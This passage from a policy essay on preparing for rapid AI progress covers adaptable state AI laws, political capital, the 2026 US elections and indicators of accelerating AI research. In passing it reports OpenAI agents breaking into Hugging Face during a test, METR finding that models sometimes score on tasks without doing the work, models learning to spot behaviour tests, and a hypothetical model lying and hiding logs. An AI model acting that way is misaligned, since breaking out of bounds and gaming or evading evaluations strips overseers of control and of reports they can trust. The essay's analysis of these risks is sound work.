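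However, the main changes in both places eased the rules for AI companies. New York lowered its fines, and the EU postponed many high-risk duties by 16 months, although it also added new bans. Companies can weaken a good rule through a review as easily as regulators can repair a bad one. In the parliament example, suppose lobbying has a 30 percent chance of removing most of the rule's benefit if the rule fits, cutting the harm it prevents from 10 units to 2. Acting now with reliable repeal would then be worth 2.8 units instead of 4. Flexible rules therefore need protection against steady weakening, such as a requirement to publish the evidence for each change.

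The state laws require a large developer to review its own framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore respond to a new danger long before a legislature could. It can also lower its standards, as long as it publicly explains why.

### Institutions for a danger that lasts decades

If the danger returns with each generation of AI, or people lose influence gradually, a law that takes four years will still be useful. Keeping it useful in year twenty is harder. This is easier with testing institutes, incident reports and audits because they don't require anyone to guess today which danger will matter most. An institute that tests every new generation can add a test when a new danger appears. Its records also give legislators some of the knowledge they lack in the early stage of the Collingridge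 dilemma.

New York and Illinois will collect this kind of information. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could be especially useful in crunch time if a company does not release its best model.

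Both states charge large developers for the cost of running the system, which also makes it more durable because its funding depends less on whether politicians are interested in AI that year. But an office paid for by a handful of companies may become too close to them. Foundations can offset this by funding outside researchers to examine the office's work, which costs far less than running a regulator.

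The penalties may hold up less well over time. Both state laws cap most fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough for the main duties to apply, $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue, and that share shrinks as the company grows. The AI Act avoids this problem by allowing fines of up to 3 percent of a model maker's worldwide turnover.

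Preventing a slow loss of human influence also calls for early decisions about who controls AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many groups. Factories and data centres take years to build and are hard to move afterwards, so governments that want control to be divided in 2040 have to consider where these facilities go when they approve construction in the next few years.

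These institutions also need trained staff, and training takes time. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened its registration portal and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. A new state-backed research centre, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will need auditors who understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the companies they inspect. Its first audit period begins in January 2028, so a funder who wants enough of these auditors by then would have to start paying for their training in 2027.

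## Whether political capital is used up or built by use

A group that wants an AI law in force by crunch time has to start asking for support years earlier, and people disagree about whether asking uses up its political capital or builds it. Some think a senator who has done a group one favour is less willing to do another, so the group should make few demands and save its influence for the decisive one. Others think that winning a small law brings allies, teaches the group how legislatures work and gives officials a reason to trust it, while unused contacts lapse.

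*Winning is underrated in grassroots movements* gives the activists' version of the second account. Movements lose members to burnout if they never win, while a visible success attracts people who like to join something that is going well. The essay therefore recommends clear, achievable goals.

### Both accounts in one model

In the 2022 spending model that Cook and Corlouer published for the Center on Long-Term Risk, influence is mostly built by use. If a group doubles its influence, each further dollar it spends on influence achieves about 1.23 times as much. If it stops spending, its influence halves in about 2.8 years, so a group that started with 100 units would have about 29 after five years.

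Both figures are guesses with wide ranges. At one end of Cook's 90 percent range, doubling a group's influence makes further spending twice as productive. At the other end, it makes spending about 40 percent less productive, because the easy opportunities have gone or people distrust a group that seems to be gathering power. His range for the half-life runs from under three months to about four and a half years.

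The main equation also leaves out the effect that worries people who want to save, because influence in it fades with time but doesn't fall when the group asks for something. A group could therefore make a new demand every week without using up any influence. The essay's second model is closer to the bank balance, since favours from policymakers draw on the group's capacity.

A simple rule separates the two accounts. Suppose a successful campaign adds *W* units of influence, a failed one removes *L*, and the chance of success is *p*. Campaigning then raises the group's influence on average if

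*p* > *L*/(*W* + *L*)

If a win adds 10 units of influence and a defeat removes 20, the group needs a better than two-thirds chance of winning to gain influence on average. If a win adds 20 and a defeat removes 10, it needs only a better than one-third chance. Someone who sees political capital as a bank balance thinks *W* is zero or negative, because the group uses up a favour even when it wins. In that case, it should campaign only when the law itself is worth the lost influence.

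### Having a proposal ready

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied why the American government takes up some ideas and ignores others. He argued that for a major change to happen, people have to recognise a problem, somebody has to have a workable proposal, and politicians have to be willing to act, all at the same time. These conditions usually develop separately. When they come together, they open a policy window, a limited period in which a change is easier to achieve than usual. The window closes when attention moves on, key officials leave, or politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

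Some chances to pass a law come at a known time, such as after an election, and others come after a disaster. Legislators have little time to design a good law after a disaster, so they tend to use proposals that already exist. Writing those proposals in advance takes money and time but very little goodwill, because nobody has to vote for a draft. Both accounts of political capital therefore support writing them early.

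The two views of political capital differ on whether to promote a proposal before the policy window opens. Kingdon thought early promotion helped. He described a long period of "softening up", in which advocates give speeches and introduce bills that have no chance of passing, until the idea no longer seems strange. If political capital works like a bank balance, those failed bills use some of it up.

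### What tornado warnings can teach about false alarms

One risk is that people stop listening to warnings. Some of the best evidence comes from tornado warnings. About 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a paper by Lim, Liu and Egnoto.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. When the share of false alarms in an area was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. But when forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which reduces false alarms, they missed more tornadoes, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

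Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but didn't observe whether people took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. Their estimates imply that the odds of a resident taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower if the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. Yet most residents thought false alarms were rare, and the actual ratio didn't predict how common they believed false alarms were. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

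Lim and colleagues used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm ratio didn't predict whether people protected themselves, but people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

Only part of this evidence applies to AI. People find out within about an hour whether a tornado has come, but ten quiet years would not refute a claim that AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A forecast with a date is easier to discredit, which is why Ord sees a danger in telling ministers to expect AGI by a specific year. Unlike a family deciding whether to take shelter, legislators also hear from lobbyists on both sides before they act.

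The finding about trust may apply better to legislators. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were less frequent. If legislators are similar, a group that states its uncertainty can probably give more warnings that turn out to be false alarms before it loses credibility.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused.

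People worried about AI made progress that year, which is not what we would expect if failed demands use up influence. Britain announced its AI taskforce in April. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The letter may have helped by making these smaller steps look moderate. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many officials, who might have done the same without it.

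The letter probably had some downsides too. Six months passed without a disaster, so opponents could call the letter a false alarm, even though it hadn't predicted a disaster within that time. It listed policies for governments to adopt but came with no draft law, so a legislator who agreed with it had no bill to introduce. Some of the influence safety advocates had in 2023 also faded quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

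### SB 1047 and SB 53

California is a closer comparison because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, tried twice to pass an AI safety bill. His first, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed it. The legislature passed it anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how risky their uses were.

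Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the audits.

The earlier defeat seems to have helped. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked experts to advise him, and their June 2025 report supported much of what went into SB 53. New York moved its law closer to California's before finalizing it, and in 2026 Illinois added the independent audits that California had dropped. Wiener has since won a seat in the US House, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

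SB 53 may instead have passed because it required much less than SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed it, and several companies were already publishing frameworks similar to those it required. If that is why it passed, a modest bill might have passed in 2024, and SB 1047 delayed regulation by a year and helped unite the industry against it. The national mood had also changed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which gave California's legislators more reason to think their law would survive.

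The case counts against the strict version of the view that political capital is spent like a bank balance, because on that view a public defeat should have made the next law harder to pass. It can't show that proposing the larger bill first was the best choice, since we don't know what would have happened if the smaller bill had been proposed in 2024.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. A week later, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for much less than the signers of the 2023 letter did. They want the US government to help build tools to slow AI development in case that becomes necessary, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee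 Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* counts 1,224 signers and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

Years of argument about a pause may have made the idea familiar inside the companies, and a request for tools is easier to sign than a request to stop. But the attack may also explain the response. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. The statement opens with another reason for concern, that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Some employees might have signed it even without the attack.

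Amodei's requests grew over the same year. In January he wrote that transparency laws were the right place to start, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Another of his essays, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then cooperating globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

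This sequence is equally consistent with small requests preparing the way for larger ones and with Amodei becoming more worried as AI improved. He also runs a leading AI company, so his success in persuading a rival is weak evidence about what a campaign group could achieve.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, external auditing and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord could build influence for safety advocates, who can now hold the companies to a public promise and use the auditors' experience to write better rules. It could also make further action less likely, because politicians can say that they have already acted. Earlier advocacy may have supplied the idea of outside audits, but the July attack and the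 approaching election gave Trump and the companies their own reasons to sign an accord.

The governors of New York and Illinois signed the state laws before the attack began, in Illinois's case five days before, so the laws were not a response to it. They are better evidence for preparing early. By the time the agents broke out, legislators in both states had agreed on what counts as a serious incident and who has to report it, although the duties had not yet taken effect.

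In June, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, also proposed draft federal AI rules that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan later turned the draft into a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

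Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed another bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The July attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill, though ready quickly, might not have applied to it.

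In September, senators were working on a stronger draft. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws. Two days after that report, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone. Republican senator John Kennedy was seeking approval for a much smaller bill, which would leave the companies in control of the kill switch. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably for the rest of the year.

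In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a recognised problem and several proposals but too little political will until the elections. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In late November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. It would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats' victory explains Trahan's changes more directly than the July attack does, since Trahan no longer needed to write a bill for a Republican House.

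### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides had been preparing for the elections since 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First's main rival, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and investor Marc Andreessen.

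Public First eventually spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won (59 percent), compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85 percent). These rates are a poor guide to influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern in the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

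The two AI groups fought each other most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, lost even though Public First spent more supporting him ($15 million) than Leading the Future spent opposing him ($8 million). A legislator watching the race might have decided that sponsoring an AI law was too risky.

But winning hurt Leading the Future as well. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, later said he wouldn't give again. This complicates the view that wins build influence, because a group can win in a way that drives its supporters away.

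Both groups pulled back after the primaries. Days before the vote, they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. These figures come from Sledge's (2026) analysis of election records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, as summarised by HR NEWS (2026) in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

AI super PACs' largest bet on a general election failed when Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee had spent $4.8 million backing Graham. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. UA.News reports in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* that Public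 First also did better with Democrats than with Republicans. Donors could not rely on the winners either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules.

A cofounder of Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But many of the same candidates would probably have won without Public First's money, because Democrats won nationally. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes national conditions that favoured Democrats so strongly that they won even in Texas. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives more weight to anger about data centres.

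In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This figure combines two subjects. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no view on loss of control over AI, and might lose interest if the company agreed to pay for its own power.

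### Why elections can't wait

Members of the House who won in November 2026 will serve until January 2029, and the new senators until January 2033. A donor who expects crunch time in 2028 therefore had to give in 2026 to influence who would hold those seats during it. In Bores's race, the money had to arrive before the June primary. A donor who waited can still lobby the winners.

Early money matters within a campaign as well. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* summarises research by the political scientist Adam Bonica, who found that candidates who trail in early fundraising are more likely to drop out. In contested primaries, the candidate who raises the most usually wins. Part of this is reverse causation, since donors like to support candidates who are going to win anyway.

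An election's date limits how long a donor can wait, but it doesn't make every candidate worth supporting. In 2022 a group funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn, a pandemic specialist from the effective altruism community, in a House primary in Oregon, which he lost. Elections also recur, so someone who expects crunch time after 2030 could save for 2028, when Leading the Future also intends to spend, and use the time to find candidates with local support.

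### The case for restraint

People who want to pass a law have more to lose from political conflict than people who want to stop one. Most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January, so they will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, those votes will be hard to get. The FRONTIER Act may be an early example, because its Republican coauthor has not yet backed the version that safety advocates prefer.

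Campaigning can also create opposition. When a group threatens an industry's income, the industry has a reason to hire lobbyists and build an election fund, and both remain after the dispute ends. If the group has also predicted disasters that didn't happen, its opponents can easily use those predictions to discredit it. On this argument, safety advocates should stay on good terms with both parties and make their one large request when the danger is obvious.

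*Effective Advocacy* (2021) recommends using influence in the meantime on dull administrative changes that nobody can win attention by opposing. Rules that let civil servants use good AI models might be one example. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* argues that winning elections often isn't enough to change policy. Recent American movements elected many of their own candidates and still failed to repeal Obamacare or pass the Green New Deal.

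One reply is that the opposition would probably have organised anyway. Leading the Future copied its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, which built its super PAC to protect its own business, and AI companies and their investors have far more money at stake. If safety advocates had stayed out of politics in 2026, legislators would still have heard from Leading the Future, and they might have concluded that nobody would defend them if they supported regulation.

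The parties haven't fully divided either. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members and a Republican among its three chairs. In Utah, a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans. The White House called his bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that he then defeated a sitting Republican senator by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He plans to bring the bill back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but the bill's failure didn't end his career.

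Restraint also depends on influence keeping its value. If influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, a group that went quiet in 2026 would have about 37 percent of its influence left in 2030, when it might want to make its large request. It would also have less practice at making one. The group could slow this decline by continuing to brief officials and help them with small problems, but then it would be using its influence, as it should under the second account.

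The evidence supports a mixed approach better than either extreme. Groups can seek modest laws that have a good chance of passing, draft larger ones in private, and push for those publicly when an incident or election makes politicians willing to act. A failed campaign also doesn't have to hurt everyone who works on AI safety. If one organisation supports candidates and another tests models, the testers can stay out of elections and remain credible to the Republican senators whose votes a future bill will need.

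## How anyone would know that crunch time has begun

Holding resources for crunch time is only useful if the funder recognises it early enough to spend them. The funder could mistake a burst of progress that soon fades for crunch time and spend too early, or notice the real crunch too late.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, and spending it all at the start of crunch time would remove 10 units of harm. If it spends the money on a false start, when AI labour is still poor, it removes only 2 units and has nothing left for the real crunch, a loss of 8 units. If it waits until nine months into a 12-month crunch, it removes 3 units, a loss of 7. When a possible signal appears, the foundation should therefore spend at once if the probability that it is real exceeds 8/(8 + 7), or about 53 percent. If acting late would achieve nothing, the loss from waiting would be 10 units and the threshold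 would fall to 44 percent.

### The argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people shouldn't expect a signal everyone accepts. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when they were with two people who worked for the experimenters and ignored it.

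Yudkowsky interprets the students as more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the smoke. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

He expected nothing similar for AGI, partly because even the people building a technology often misjudge how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. People who wait for general agreement will therefore act "too late to help much, in the best case", according to a passage that MIRI (2017) quoted in its newsletter.

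In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said it is hard to find indicators that come early enough to be useful and are also too solid for sceptics to dismiss. The signals below differ mainly in how they trade earliness against solidity.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by running models on a set of mostly software tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61 hours. When METR required 80 percent success, the figure was about an hour and a half.

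These differences affect when a trigger would be met. If horizons double every four months, roughly the recent rate, the range from 5 to 61 hours covers about 14 months of progress. A funder who requires 80 percent reliability would consider any given horizon reached about a year later than one who accepts 50 percent.

METR is also running short of tasks that are long enough. It considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it thought the companies' best internal models had probably reached that level by March. When it reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16 percent illegitimate, because models sometimes score without doing the work. Even legitimate successes can overstate how useful a model is. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed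 automatic tests.

### How much of the research AI leads

A funder watching for AI that speeds up AI research could look at how much of that research AI already does. In September Anthropic published an index of this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

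Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the trend and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

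Anthropic's own models rated the work for the index, using Slack messages and other internal records, which the company acknowledges is a weakness. If a newer model gave AI more credit than its predecessor did, the share would rise even if nobody worked differently. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also points out that companies have no standard method for measuring this. A funder therefore couldn't compare Anthropic's 26 percent with a figure from OpenAI.

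A large share doesn't necessarily mean fast progress either. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At Anthropic, code reviewers have already become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The volume of code is a poor guide to the speed of research for the same reason. When Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that coding agents had plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which could still be far less than eight times.

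Cotra would prefer to know the share of code changes for which AI does most of both the writing and the reviewing. Extremely fast progress would require people to hand over approval and management to AI, as well as coding. A rise in this share could also mean that a company has become less careful, but a funder would want to know that too.

On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI chose both the definition and the measurements, so the announcement would make a poor trigger.

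### Whether progress has sped up, and why

Cotra thinks the clearest signal is observed productivity, when a company finds that it is making discoveries faster than before, but she also calls it a very late one. METR looked for this signal between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews that Anthropic provided. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

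METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

The cause of an acceleration was harder to find, because progress can speed up without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures, while the fourth showed no acceleration. New training methods and more computing power at the time of use could explain the faster improvement. After Anthropic's Mythos model did unusually well in the spring, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the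 start of an AI acceleration?* whether the jump was a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. A large run brings later progress forward but doesn't raise the long-run pace, so a funder who spent a reserve in response to such a jump would have spent it too early.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before if AI weren't helping. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

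The doubling may not extend to messier work. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR thought progress on "messy" tasks might be slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison.

Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It had reason to doubt them, because software developers in its own 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

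### Why the 2026 readings conflict

Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in a private version of the report, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, with Claude Opus 5.5, in which it put the speedup at 1.5 or more but found no sustained doubling. It gave a figure of 1.7 in a later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

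Much of this conflict arises because the number is uncertain and close to the threshold of 2. The readings also cover different models and dates. Together, they show a substantial acceleration that probably grew stronger during the year. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR nevertheless concluded that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

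People also disagree about whether the acceleration will feed on itself. In a July paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. Progress could still be running at twice its old rate. At that rate, ten years' worth of progress would take five years, or two and a half if the rate doubled again each year. Cotra pictures crunch time as ten or more years of progress in a year or two, so a constant doubled pace falls well short of it but could be the beginning.

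### What AI does for safety organisations

The tests that Cotra wants foundations to run on their own work can also signal that crunch time has begun. They are more relevant than benchmark scores to a foundation that plans to buy AI labour. METR has tried this on a small scale by examining 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Asking staff how much AI helps them isn't enough. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubts that the effect is so large. A better test would assign similar projects at random to teams with and without the newest AI, then ask experts who don't know which teams had the AI to judge the results. Repeating the Kirgis experiment with each new generation of models would also help, by showing whether expert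 reviewers still reject the agents' papers.

Cotra worries that AI could become very good at AI research before it can do anything else, in which case these tests could miss the start of crunch time. A poor result would then be a good reason to hold off on buying AI labour, but it wouldn't show that crunch time is far away. The foundation might need to pay people or support a slowdown instead.

It would also need to know whether it could trust the AI systems it was paying for. On 16 November Girit and colleagues at METR reported that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often by noticing that a situation looks fake. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it used to be.

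### What outsiders can see

The strongest evidence of acceleration came from models the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

| Signal | What outsiders can see | What only companies, or evaluators they admit, can see |
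|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks | METR's results for public models | Results for the newest internal models |
| Research led by AI | Totals that Anthropic publishes | The work records behind them |
| Acceleration | Public benchmarks and METR's conclusions about Anthropic | Most of the evidence for those conclusions |
| Help for safety groups | The groups' own trials | What unreleased models could do for them |

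Even METR's access has limits. It has studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but its November assessment of acceleration covers only Anthropic. Anthropic could remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to go faster.

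Outsiders also get information late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. The public learned this 16 weeks later, a delay that would take up almost a third of a 12-month crunch.

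Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they are releasing a product. She also wants them to report how they use AI internally, the results of any randomised trials, and serious incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs. She doubts that benchmark scores alone would alarm anyone, because models regularly reach the top of a benchmark and researchers then replace it with a harder one.

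Companies have reasons not to report their progress. If one reports rapid progress, rivals may copy it, and if it reports slow progress, investors may lose confidence. An independent body could combine the companies' figures and publish only an industry total, but there are so few companies that people might guess which one caused a change in the total.

Cotra thinks public reporting is better than reporting only to a government office, which may have too few technical staff to interpret the data quickly. She also expects a warning to require a society-wide debate in which known sceptics can examine the evidence and change their minds. Rumours from company staff reach AI safety groups in San Francisco, but she doubts those rumours could justify costly action in Washington or Brussels.

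Measuring these things also requires researchers who want to do it. In late 2023 Cotra invited proposals for benchmarks and, separately, for other kinds of evidence about AI's effects. The second invitation attracted much less interest, but it helped produce LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts and skilled forecasters make detailed predictions about the coming months and years. A funder can use the panel to see whose view of AI has been more accurate so far.

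### What a trigger has to contain

The reaction to METR's November report fits Yudkowsky's argument fairly well. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said it was hard to tell how much AI was speeding up the company's research and promised a separate analysis. Two weeks later, investors bought Anthropic's shares in a record listing. But a foundation doesn't need everyone to agree before it spends its own money. By writing down a trigger in advance, it can give its staff the permission to act that the students in the smoky room lacked.

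A usable trigger names a measure, a threshold, a person who decides and an amount to release. For example:

- **Measure:** an outside evaluator's central estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at a leading company, based on internal data.
- **Threshold:** a factor of 2.
- **Decision:** the foundation's research director has 14 days to stop the release and must give written reasons for doing so.
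- **Amount:** $200 million for AI labour, from suppliers the foundation has already chosen.

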